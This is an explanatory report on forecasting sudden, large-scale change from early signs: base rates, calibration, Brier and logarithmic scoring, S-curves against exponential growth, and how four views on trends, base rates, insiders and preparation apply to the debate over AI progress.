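# Forecasting sudden, large-scale change from early signs: the record of experts and the public, and what it implies for AI

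## What sudden change, early signs and calibration mean

Forecasting sudden, large-scale change means estimating, while the evidence is still thin, whether a pandemic, a revolution, a financial crisis or a technological surge has begun, and how far it will go. Epidemiologists, intelligence analysts, economists and investors do this professionally, and many amateurs do it in public forecasting tournaments. Forecasters can miss a coming change or raise a false alarm, which is a warning of a large change that does not happen within the stated time. Artificial intelligence has made the subject more pressing because people who look at the same few years of progress disagree about whether a much larger change has begun.

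In this report, a change is sudden when it happens faster than people and institutions had planned to adjust. Such a change can come from a steady process. If a city's cases double every week, four patients in the second week become about four thousand by the twelfth, with no change in the weekly growth rate.

### What a forecast can be about

Forecasts of sudden change have three kinds of target. A measured quantity, such as weekly cases of a disease, the cost of a solar panel or a test score, has a value on any date, so a forecast of it can be slightly wrong or very wrong. A dated event, such as a regime falling or an AI system winning a gold medal in a mathematics competition, either happens by the deadline or does not. Wide social effects, such as those on jobs or economic growth, show up late in the statistics and have many causes, so people can dispute for years whether the forecast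 came true.

It is easy to take a forecast of one for a forecast of another. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, separate the first existence of an AI capability from its deployment in ordinary work and from its effects on society. By artificial general intelligence, or AGI, they mean systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could, they point out, both be right. Their precedent is electrification, where productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power. (They add that software spreads far faster than electric motors did, so the lag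 need not repeat.)

Forecast dates can differ by decades depending on the event being forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. Definitions do not explain all disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

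### Early signs and the forecasts to compare them with

An early sign is an observation made before a large change that is more likely if the change is coming than if it is not. Even a strong early sign can leave the change unlikely. Suppose that of 1,000 waves of mass protest, 10 end with the fall of the government, and that soldiers mutiny in 5 of those 10 and in 50 of the other 990. Mutiny is then a strong sign, because it is about ten times as common in waves that bring down the government as in those that don't. Yet only 5 of the 55 waves with a mutiny end in a fall. An observer who sees a mutiny is right to become much more worried, since the chance of a fall has risen from 1% to 9%, but someone who predicts that the government will survive will still be right ten times out of eleven.

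The 1% in this example is a base rate, the frequency of a given kind of event in comparable past cases. The rate depends on which cases count as comparable. Protests under dictatorships will give a different rate from protests during a recession, and no rule determines which set the present case belongs to.

Two other simple forecasts are used as baselines, mostly for measured quantities. A trend extrapolation assumes that the past rate of change will continue, while a no-change forecast repeats the latest value. If weekly cases have run 100, 200, 400, the trend extrapolation gives 800 for next week and the no-change forecast gives 400. A more complex method is worth considering only if it is more accurate than the no-change forecast.

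### Why different kinds of growth look alike at first

Trend extrapolation has its own weakness, because very different processes can begin the same way. For example, four quantities might all start at 10. The first gains 2 every month, and the second grows by 20% a month without limit. The other two start at almost the same 20% rate but follow S-shaped curves that level off at 200 and 1,000.

| Month | Linear | Exponential | S-shaped, ceiling 200 | S-shaped, ceiling 1,000 |
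|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 10 | 30 | 62 | 49 | 59 |
| 20 | 50 | 383 | 134 | 279 |
| 30 | 70 | 2,374 | 185 | 706 |

The four look the same before month 3 when their values are rounded, but by month 30 the largest is more than thirty times the smallest.

S-shaped curves, or sigmoids, describe epidemics that run out of people to infect and products that run out of buyers. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace the resemblance to the equation of the commonest sigmoid, the logistic curve:

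y′ = k · (1 − y/L) · y

Here y is the quantity, y′ its rate of change, k the growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small beside L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to y′ = k · y, which is exponential growth. Early data therefore contain a lot of information about k but very little about L. More early data may not help. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves that are purely exponential up to half their ceiling, so even infinitely many error-free readings taken before that point would not be enough to determine L.

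They also simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted logistic curves to it as it unfolded. Until the real turning point arrived, the fits kept placing it close to the date of the fit. Real forecasters have had the same problem. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak in late October 2020 and that infections worldwide would total 14.12 million. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times as high.

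The claim that "every exponential ends" is true in a finite world, but it isn't a forecast unless it includes where the growth will end. People who simply extend the curve know the growth rate but don't know the ceiling either. People also tend to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor per period, which psychologists call exponential growth bias.

### Calibration and discrimination

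A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives a coup a 20% chance and it happens, she may have judged badly or been unlucky. With many forecasts, we can measure her calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about one in five of the events to which she gives 20% will happen. Discrimination is how much higher her probabilities are for events that happen than for events that do not.

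In a hypothetical example, Ruth, Paul and Dora each forecast whether the government will fall this year in each of ten countries. Five countries are quiet and five have unrest. Two governments fall, both in countries with unrest.

| | Ruth | Paul | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrest, government falls (2 countries) | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| Unrest, government survives (3 countries) | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| Quiet, government survives (5 countries) | 20% | 0% | 0% |
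| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.245 |

Ruth forecasts the base rate for every government. She is perfectly calibrated, since two of her ten governments fell, but she has no discrimination. Her forecasts are useless as warnings because they can't help a foreign ministry that can evacuate only some of its embassies decide which ones. Paul is also perfectly calibrated, since two of his five 40% forecasts came true, and his forecasts do show the ministry which governments are more likely to fall. Dora picks out the same governments as Paul, but her probabilities are far too high.

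The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions; lower is better. In Ruth's case, the two falls add (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 each and the eight survivals add (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 each, for a total of 1.6, or 0.16 per question. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, as Lu (2025) notes in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. Dora's score is only slightly better than that, despite her insight into where trouble lay.

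*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a starker example from the weather. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who says 50% each day is as well calibrated in the long run as one who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry ones. The paper also cites a 1998 proof by Foster and Vohra that some procedures guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run whatever the weather does, with no knowledge of meteorology. Calibration alone therefore doesn't prove expertise. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than a failure to tell cases apart, at least in hindsight. Once Dora learns that events she gave a 90% chance happened 40% of the time, she can relabel her forecasts and match Paul exactly. Relabelling can't do the same for Ruth, because her forecasts are all identical.

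According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), more informative predictions let people fit their decisions better to what they stand to gain or lose, but are harder to keep calibrated. Anyone who departs from the base rate also risks false alarms. If a 40% forecast counts as a warning, three of Paul's five warnings were false alarms, even though he made no mistake. A critic who counted only false alarms would prefer Ruth, who never raises one.

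### Experts, superforecasters and the public

A domain expert is a person whose training or work lies in the field that a question concerns. The label is relative to the question: a virologist is a domain expert on how a virus spreads and a layman on whether parliament will close the schools. A superforecaster is someone whom tournament organisers have picked out for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. (The word is a registered trademark of Good Judgment Inc. Lu, who compared language models with proven forecasters hired by the forecasting site Metaculus, first used it and then switched to "expert forecasters" when he or she learned of the trademark.)

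The public means everyone who is not an expert. Researchers study its judgements through opinion polls and experiments. Users of forecasting sites do not represent the public well, because they are volunteers who enjoy forecasting.

AI researchers know the systems but have no particular training in forecasting, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but usually aren't experts in AI. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise.

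### How people measure AI progress

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models once the leading ones get similar, high scores. On MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which the leading models' scores clustered in the high 80s. Researchers then move to a harder test, but its scores are on a different scale, so they can't be used to extend the old trend line.

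A time horizon avoids the break by expressing difficulty in human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks these horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the system's success rate against the time the people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Neither figure measures how long the system can work unattended. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as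 unreliable with its current tasks. METR extrapolates the trend as an exponential because it sees no slowdown in the data and because the early part of an S-curve is consistent with a wide range of ceilings.

A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, uses 41 benchmarks. Models score higher if they do well on hard benchmarks, and benchmarks count as hard if capable models do badly on them. The scale is arbitrary, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The AI company Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and cautioned that the AECI covers tasks that are easy to check and could overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a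 la IA* (2026).

Whether AI progress looks exponential depends partly on the scale used. AI capabilities rise roughly in a straight line on the ECI but exponentially in time horizons. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither really measures capability.

### Why the record is hard to read

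Pandemics, revolutions and technological surges are too rare for us to check forecasts of them as a weather service checks its forecasts of rain. Suppose an analyst gives some catastrophe a 5% chance each year, and twenty years pass without it. A quiet run of that length had a 36% chance if 5% was correct and an 82% chance if the true figure was 1%, so it barely helps us tell which figure is right. Forecasts of AGI are even harder to check because, as Sarma and colleagues put it, this is a one-time event that had not occurred when they wrote, and nobody can have a track record on it.

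Large, sudden changes also differ so much that a good record of forecasting one kind is weak evidence about forecasting another. The influenza of 1918, the fall of the Berlin Wall and the spread of the smartphone have little in common beyond their size.

People also usually identify early signs after the fact. Historians write more about governments that fell than about those that showed the same signs and lasted another thirty years, so the signs come to look more predictive than they were. In the protest example, a scholar who studied only the ten fallen governments would find mutiny in half of them and miss the fifty mutinies that governments survived.

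Calibration on ruptures therefore has to be inferred from questions that resemble them in some respect and recur often enough to score, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until June, how the cost of a technology falls over decades, or what next year's benchmark scores will be. How far the skill carries over is uncertain. Lu's questions resolved 38 days after the forecast on average, and Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short, precise questions and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. Doing badly on these easier questions is therefore a stronger reason to distrust a forecaster on ruptures than doing well is to trust one.

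## Four views on how to read early signs

In *Something big is happening in AI*, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer (2026) asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed a little odd. About three weeks later, he wrote, the whole world had changed. He thinks AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. He posted the essay on X on 10 February 2026 as "Something Big Is Happening", and *Fortune* ran a shorter version the next day. Twyman, who reproduces much of the original in the newsletter post *Something Big Is Happening For Sure*, reports that Shumer's essay had 82 million views.

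Max Read replied the same week in *A.I.'s pandemic moment*. He wrote that COVID-19 had lately become the favourite metaphor of AI's biggest enthusiasts, which he put down partly to "a short historical memory". He argued that since ChatGPT came out in 2022, talk about AI had passed through several smaller hype cycles inside one long one. During the first, which lasted through most of 2023, the loudest voices were already predicting that AI would soon cause chaos and transform society.

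### What the February 2020 analogy claims

The analogy between COVID-19 and AI is partly about growth. Something that keeps doubling looks negligible until shortly before it is everywhere, which was true of the virus and might be true of AI. The comparison of how people react is much weaker. Most people dismissed the early warnings about COVID-19, but people also dismiss warnings that turn out to be wrong. If dismissal is about as common before false alarms as before real changes, it isn't evidence that a change is coming.

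Shumer does offer other evidence, mostly from his own job. He describes in plain English an app he wants, leaves the computer for four hours, and comes back to finished software that the AI system has already tested by clicking through it. A couple of months earlier, he was still guiding the system and making edits. According to @IT's *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告*, a Japanese summary of the original post, he also cited the trend in METR's time horizons, which had gone from about ten minutes to about five hours in roughly a year. He also argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, quoting OpenAI's statement that its GPT-5.3-Codex model "was instrumental in creating itself" (the passage is reproduced in BusinessToday's *‘If your job happens on a screen, AI is coming’*).

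Several of his critics accepted what he said about the technology. Read, who had no real experience of programming, used Anthropic's Claude Code to build a small tool for his newsletter and found it "extremely cool and impressive", though it would save him only about ten minutes a week. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, agreed that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but called the rest of the essay irresponsible. *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026) agrees that other professions will follow programming. The critics mostly disputed how quickly the change in programmers' work would affect everyone else's lives.

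John Coogan argues in *AI Is Not Covid* that COVID-19 cases followed a logistic curve, not an exponential one. This is correct but does little to support his objection, because about a billion people reported infections before the curve flattened, by his own rough figure, and the upheaval that Shumer describes came in the first few weeks.

Coogan's other, better objection is that AI that writes software will affect people very unevenly, whereas anyone could catch COVID-19, so it made sense to warn everyone. A surgeon might pay less for his booking system, but his patients will still want him to operate. Coogan expects a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. Similarly, Pedro Pavón argues in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that the virus was "indifferent to human institutions", but AI has to get through procurement cycles, regulation and liability rules before it changes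 how a hospital or a bank works.

Shumer concedes some of this, writing that the effects will take time to spread through the economy and that licensing and regulation will slow adoption in some industries. The remaining dispute is over how long that takes. He reports that people who build AI systems expect what programmers have gone through to reach other professions within one to five years, and that some expect it sooner. In Twyman's copy of the original post, Shumer adds that he thinks sooner is more likely, a remark that the *Fortune* version lacks.

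Behind this exchange are four more general views about what to do with early signs. Few people hold only one of them.

### Extend the trend

The first view is that the best forecast continues the measured trend, and that forecasters should distrust any feeling that the result is absurd. Benjamin Todd argues for this view in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), largely from his own mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts about halfway between it and the older trend. Progress kept to the faster trend, and several of his forecasts were too slow.

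He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a test. Suppose the best score on a hard benchmark goes from 2% to 4% in a year. It is natural to think of this as a gain of two points, which would bring the score to 12% after four more years. If the score is doubling, it will be 64% by then. On this way of counting, as Todd puts it, going from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as going from 10% to 20%. (The doubling can't go on for long on a scale that stops at 100%, but a forecaster who counts in points will be surprised well before then.)

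The view is also attractive because errors about the present matter less than they seem to. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point, since it hardly matters whether a model's true time horizon is 12 hours or 16. Growing from 12 hours to 16 takes about three months if time horizons double every seven months, and about six weeks if they double every three and a half. People who disagree about how good today's systems are may therefore differ by only a couple of months in their forecasts.

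There is also a moral argument for speaking up. In *On "armchair epidemiology"*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (March 2020) defended amateurs who had warned their friends about the pandemic. He thought it was worse for people to stay silent out of fear when they could see exponential growth coming that would kill people they loved. The first reader to reply had been mildly concerned in late January, made basic preparations by mid-February, and then "just sort of… stopped". The reader kept wondering why they had never tried to extrapolate how bad it might get.

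The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI systems to speed up AI research, so that progress outruns the present trend. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes very fast progress to AGI and beyond. Todd notes that the scenario was a modal forecast, meaning the single most likely course of events, and that the group's median dates were later. The most likely date and the median date can be far apart. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028 and smaller chances in each later year, then 2027 is the most likely year, even though there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year. People misread *AI 2027* when they treat it as a prediction that the group thought more likely than not to come true.

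The main difficulty for trend extenders is that they can't tell from the measured trend alone which stretch of it to extend. A time horizon of five hours, about the figure in Shumer's post, would grow to about 54 hours in two years if it doubled every seven months. That is a little over one working week. If it doubled every three and a half months, it would reach about 580 hours, which is more than three months of full-time work. Forecasters could defend either figure as an extension of the data.

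It is also unclear what the trend line measures. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* accepts that an AI able to do anything a person could do remotely in a month would be ready to automate much of the economy. It denies that METR's results predict such an AI within five years, because the tasks come from fields where models are especially proficient and leave out the kinds of problems they struggle with. Extending the line can forecast performance on similar tasks, but a forecast about law or nursing needs a separate argument.

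*METR Time Horizons*, which favours the faster trend, argues that at least one of three things must be true: the pace slows a good deal in 2026 or 2027, AI systems max out the benchmarks without amounting to AGI, or AGI is on track for the late 2020s. A slowdown would count against the forecast. Even on the slower of the two trends, time horizons should more than triple in a year, so a year in which they failed to double would count against both. If systems maxed out the benchmarks without amounting to AGI, the extrapolation would have been right, but the people who relied on it would have been wrong about what it meant.

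### Start from base rates

Someone who starts from base rates first asks how often warnings of this kind have come true, then looks at the details of the present case. Many superforecasters work this way. They reason that every past alarm that failed also came with an impressive story about why this time was different, so a vivid story is very weak evidence that the present warning is right.

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, applies this to claims that AI is about to revolutionize every aspect of human life. He thinks that writers who make such claims have abandoned "even the most minimal evidentiary standards", and that AI has produced arguably the most profound hype cycle in American media since the terrorism panic after September 11. An article in UnHerd adds that for AI "the day of reckoning is forever postponed", and compares enthusiasts with followers of QAnon,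 who also need constant reassurance that the great event is coming. The comparison is rude, but it's true that a forecast without a deadline can't be proved wrong. Shumer does give a deadline at one point, writing that the capability for massive disruption "could be here by the end of this year", but "could" makes it hard to say what would prove him wrong.

(The same goes for sceptics who say that AI will hit a wall but don't say when.)

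Low base rates are one part of the case. Another is that growth that looks exponential usually levels off, and institutions absorb a technology slowly even when it keeps improving. The best-known version of the argument about institutions is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay separates advances in AI methods, the development of useful products from them, and adoption, where people and organisations change how they operate. Each step has its own delays. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to decide who checks the output and who is liable for errors, and a better model does little to speed up those decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to change a great deal over decades.

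Nathan Lambert works on AI and is impressed by it, but in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* (2026) he concludes that it "is still a rounding error in everyday life". He wrote in September 2026 after taking a few weeks off for his wedding, during which he had used AI only for search and to make a seating chart. The industrial revolutions gave ordinary people cheap clothing, preserved food, indoor plumbing and bicycles. AI has so far given them few new goods that they can touch, and he suspects that many of its later benefits will be too indirect for people to notice. For example, a patient whose family doctor prescribes a miracle cure may never learn that AI was involved.

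Lambert describes the present as the first five years of a 50-year diffusion of AI. He thinks it very likely that in 50 years the average American's home, appliances and relationships will look much as they do today. Yet he also believes that AI already is, or will quickly become, as fundamental as electricity for knowledge work, which he says makes up about half of the US economy. He compares this to Engels' pause, the period from 1790 to 1840 when British output per head grew rapidly while working-class wages stagnated. Such a change can suddenly replace some people's work even if it is slow to improve most people's lives.

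Lambert's essay also shows how much a forecast depends on which past cases are treated as comparable. He compares AI with the industrial revolution, so he predicts a very large change that takes generations. Someone who compared it with 3D television would predict a small change that was over in a few years. Forecasters' opinions can therefore affect the result through their choice of cases, even though the method is meant to keep those opinions out.

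Forecasters who rely on a low base rate will be wrong on the rare occasion when the alarm is real. They accept this, so one such miss is not an argument against their approach. Repeatedly underestimating how much would change and how soon, across several different measures, would be an argument against it, because it would mean that either they had picked the wrong comparison cases or past cases were a poor guide. The claim about institutions would be in doubt if AI had a clear effect on productivity or employment across many industries within a few years, instead of the decades that electrification took. A high benchmark score wouldn't count against that claim, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to advance faster than their use.

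### Trust those with inside access

The people who build AI systems see results before anyone else. Even an outsider who carefully extends a public trend line may be using data that insiders consider out of date. So if many insiders are alarmed, the argument goes, the rest of us should assume that they have seen evidence that isn't public.

The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein brought this view to a wide public in March 2025. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2025), an interview with Max Read, opens with Klein's report that "person after person" from AI labs and government had come to him to say that AGI was "really about to happen". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further the year before in his essay *Situational Awareness*. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports that he believed "perhaps a few hundred people in the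 world" realised what was about to hit us.

Aschenbrenner says these few hundred people succeeded in the past because they trusted the trend lines when others called them crazy. Anyone can look up a trend line, so this is an argument for the first view. Shumer's position is similar. He presents himself as close enough "to feel the ground shake first", but says that he has almost no influence on events and that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the future. His evidence comes from models that any reader could use for $20 a month, which counts in his favour because readers can check his claims.

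How much it helps a forecaster to see unreleased models depends on the question. It should help a lot with predicting benchmark scores over the next few months. It should help less with predicting AI five years ahead, because today's unreleased results will be public long before then. It gives little advantage in predicting what employers will do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has predicted that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He knows more than almost anyone about AI, but his forecast also depends on how employers such as law firms and insurance companies hire, and he has no particular expertise in that.

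#### The charge of self-interest

The usual complaint about insiders is that they profit when people believe them. AI companies need investors, customers and recruits, and a story about imminent transformation helps attract all three. Shumer runs an AI company and invests in the field, and his essay tells readers to subscribe to the best models and to follow him on X for advice on which those are. Read recalled that Shumer last attracted this much attention for what Read called fraudulent claims about a language model Shumer had trained.

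Self-interest makes a forecast less informative, though not necessarily false, because an interested party might say the same thing whether or not a great change was coming. Suppose insiders announce an imminent leap in 90% of the years when one follows and in 80% of the years when none does. If leaps come in one year out of five, hearing the announcement should raise our estimate from 20% to only 22%. The result is the same whether or not the insiders are lying. They could be sincere, since people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it, and then spend their days with colleagues who expect the same.

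The best reply from defenders of insiders is that readers who know insiders consistently predict change too early can move the dates back and still use the information. Todd suggests that anyone who assumed that what AI company leaders predicted in six months would take six to eighteen would have done pretty well. But he worked out this correction in hindsight, from 18 months of fast progress. It might be far too small in a slower period, when the leaders would have the same incentives but less progress to report.

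Another reply is that self-interest doesn't clearly favour alarming forecasts. Lambert thinks the industry has damaged itself with "proclamations of doom and mass unemployment", which feed a political backlash against data centres and AI in general. A company that only wanted to sell software would surely avoid telling voters that it was about to eliminate the entry-level jobs their children would apply for. But the same forecast could attract investors, because it implies the product might replace a large wage bill. Without evidence on which effect is stronger, we can't use self-interest alone to decide which way to adjust the forecasts.

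Shumer turns the accusation on his critics, writing that anyone who still says AI is hitting a wall has not used the current models, has "an incentive to downplay what's happening", or is judging by outdated experience from 2024. This is a poor argument because it leaves no room for informed, honest disagreement, and a believer in any theory could say the same about its critics.

A better defence would compare insiders' forecasts with those of outsiders who use only published results, on the same questions and at the same time. If the insiders were no more accurate even on the next half-year's benchmark scores, where secret knowledge should help most, there would be no reason to give them special weight on anything else. It would also count against them if their predicted dates kept slipping by larger amounts, because a correction like Todd's works only while the bias stays roughly constant.

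### Prepare for several outcomes

Everyone discussed so far is looking for a better number, but the economist Timur Kuran and the risk writer Nassim Taleb doubt that a good enough one exists for the largest changes. Kuran thinks revolutions take even the revolutionaries by surprise because people hide their discontent until enough others have shown theirs. An observer would need to know how close each person is to joining in, and people are concealing that. A small protest that will fizzle out can look much the same on the first day as one that will bring down the state.

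AI might have hidden thresholds of its own. A system that gets 95% of a task right still needs someone to check its work, so that person still has a job. If the error rate keeps falling steadily, checking may eventually no longer be worth the wages. Employment could then fall suddenly without any jump in measured capability. Shumer describes a similar change in his own work, where he guided and edited for a while and then, within a couple of months, no longer needed to. We couldn't work out where the threshold lies for accountants from a trend line for capability or from the history of past technologies.

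In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb concludes that decisions about rare events should rest mainly on their consequences, which we can often work out, and less on their probabilities, which we mostly can't. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, an online post written before anyone knew how far the coronavirus would spread, shows why this might be sensible. At the time, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 19% chance that the virus would spread to billions of people. Anyone who planned only for the most likely outcome, that it wouldn't, would have done nothing. The post predicted at least millions of deaths if the virus did spread that far. It urged readers to take in how it feels to face a one-in-five chance of a major global disaster, because the same situation would probably arise again in the coming decades.

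Simple arithmetic shows how far this approach can do without forecasts. Suppose a disruption would cost a household 20 units, and a precaution would prevent the whole loss. If the precaution costs 1 unit, it is worth taking whenever the chance of disruption is above 5%, so two people who put the chance at 10% and 60% should both take it. If it costs 10 units, it is worth taking only when the chance is above 50%, so only the second person should take it. The approach therefore lets people set aside disagreements about probability when protection is cheap, but not when it is expensive.

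Shumer's advice contains both sorts of precaution. He recommends building up savings, taking care with new debt and spending an hour a day experimenting with AI. Most of this requires little sacrifice, and a household would probably be glad of the savings even if AI stalled. He also tells parents to rethink the standard advice about good grades, college and a stable professional job, which could be very damaging if he is wrong. Read advised against changing your life, career or finances because of an essay on X. That seems right for big decisions but too strict for small ones.

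The weakness of this view is that nobody can prepare for everything. A government that stockpiles against pandemics has less to spend on floods. Saying that AI deserves preparation and an alien invasion doesn't is already a rough forecast. "Expect surprises" is also compatible with anything that happens, so the view can be tested only if it includes a more definite claim, that forecasters can't tell coming ruptures from false alarms with useful accuracy. It would count against the view if some group had repeatedly written down, beforehand, much higher probabilities for the revolutions, crashes and epidemics that came than for the ones that didn't. It would also count against the view if people who hedged broadly had generally ended up worse off than people who followed the best available forecast.

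### Where the views part

These disagreements are narrower than the tone of the debate suggests. Todd, who extrapolates trends in AI capability, agreed with most forecasters that employment and GDP would show no large effects by now. Lambert, who expects kitchens to look the same in 50 years, also expects AI agents to improve rapidly within 18 months. The remaining differences are mostly about facts, and about one question of method that needs to be answered first.

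Forecasts of this kind may be impossible to score. If a rupture happens once in a lifetime and the forecasts about it are vague, each side can interpret the outcome in its own favor, and no view is ever shown to be wrong. Trend extenders and believers in base rates each claim to be the more accurate, so they depend on scoring more than Taleb and Kuran do.

Trend extenders tell us to override our intuitions about growth, which is good advice only if those intuitions err in a consistent direction. Researchers can test whether people underrate growth through experiments on ordinary people, and by looking at what the public and the experts expected in the first months of COVID-19. Even if people do underrate growth, extending a trend helps only where the trend lasts. A forecaster who corrects for a bias against exponentials when the curve is about to flatten will do worse than someone who never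 heard of the bias. The costs of solar panels, computer chips and other technologies over several decades give some idea of how often trends flatten.

The rate of false alarms is harder to establish, though Read and deBoer both rely on the idea that there have been a great many. To find the rate, someone would have to list the alarms before knowing how they turned out. The same list would show how many ruptures came without an alarm, which matters just as much but which sceptics mention less often.

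The record of forecasts about AI is short but now long enough to be useful. Todd finds that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This appears to favour trends and insiders over base rates. However, rapid progress makes anyone who predicted it look good, whatever their reasons, and some of the same people were also making predictions before 2024.

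## How to score forecasts of rare or unfinished events

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a number, and some natural-looking rules reward lying. Suppose a forecaster believes that a government has a 20% chance of falling this year, and her penalty is the gap between her stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the government falls and 0 if it doesn't. If she says 20%, her expected penalty is 0.32, since the gap will be 0.8 one time in five and 0.2 the rest of the time. If she says 0%, her expected penalty is only 0.20, so she has a reason to deny a risk that she thinks is real.

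The Brier score squares the gap, which removes the temptation. Her expected score is now 0.16 if she says 20% and still 0.20 if she says 0%. More generally, if she believes the probability is q but says p, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her forecast doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when p = q. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe.

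The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. It is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so lower is again better. It differs from the Brier score most on small probabilities. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.980 and 0.9998, although the second forecaster thought the event a hundred times less likely. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

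(Neither rule guarantees honesty in a contest where only the top scorer wins a prize. Someone who has to beat hundreds of rivals may do better to exaggerate and hope for luck.)

### A hundred countries and two coups

Suppose three people forecast whether each of 100 countries will have a coup this year, and two countries do. Noah gives every country a 0% chance, and Beth gives each 2%. Clara gives 50% to four countries, including the two that have coups, and 0% to the other 96.

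| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Noah (0% everywhere) | 0.0200 | infinite |
| Beth (2% everywhere) | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| Clara (50% for four countries) | 0.0100 | 0.028 |

Clara is clearly the best on both scores. But the Brier score hardly distinguishes Noah, who thinks coups are impossible, from Beth, who knows exactly how common they are. A sensible person who gave every country a 5% chance would score 0.0205, slightly worse than Noah. And if each country had an independent 2% risk, about 13% of years would have no coup, and Noah's score in those years would be perfect.

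The logarithmic score gives Noah an infinite penalty, so no later success can repair his average. This suits questions about catastrophes, where ruling out an event that then happens is the worst possible mistake. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, suggest logarithmic scoring for wars that might kill millions because it is "extremely punitive toward missing tiny-probability events". The rule is harsh for everyday use, though. Clara also said 0% for 96 countries, so a coup in any of them would have given her an infinite penalty too. Forecasters can protect themselves by saying 0% only when they think the event is impossible.

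### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide the Brier score into three parts. Take all the cases in which a forecaster stated the same probability p, and let f be the share of them in which the event happened. Let w be the share of all cases that fall in this group, and let b be how often the event happened overall. Then, adding up over the groups,

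Brier score = Σ w(p − f)² − Σ w(f − b)² + b(1 − b)

Murphy called the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures poor calibration, so a high value is bad despite the name. Resolution is higher when the event is much more common in some groups than in others. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
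|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |
| Beth | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Clara | 0 | 0.0096 | 0.0196 | 0.0100 |

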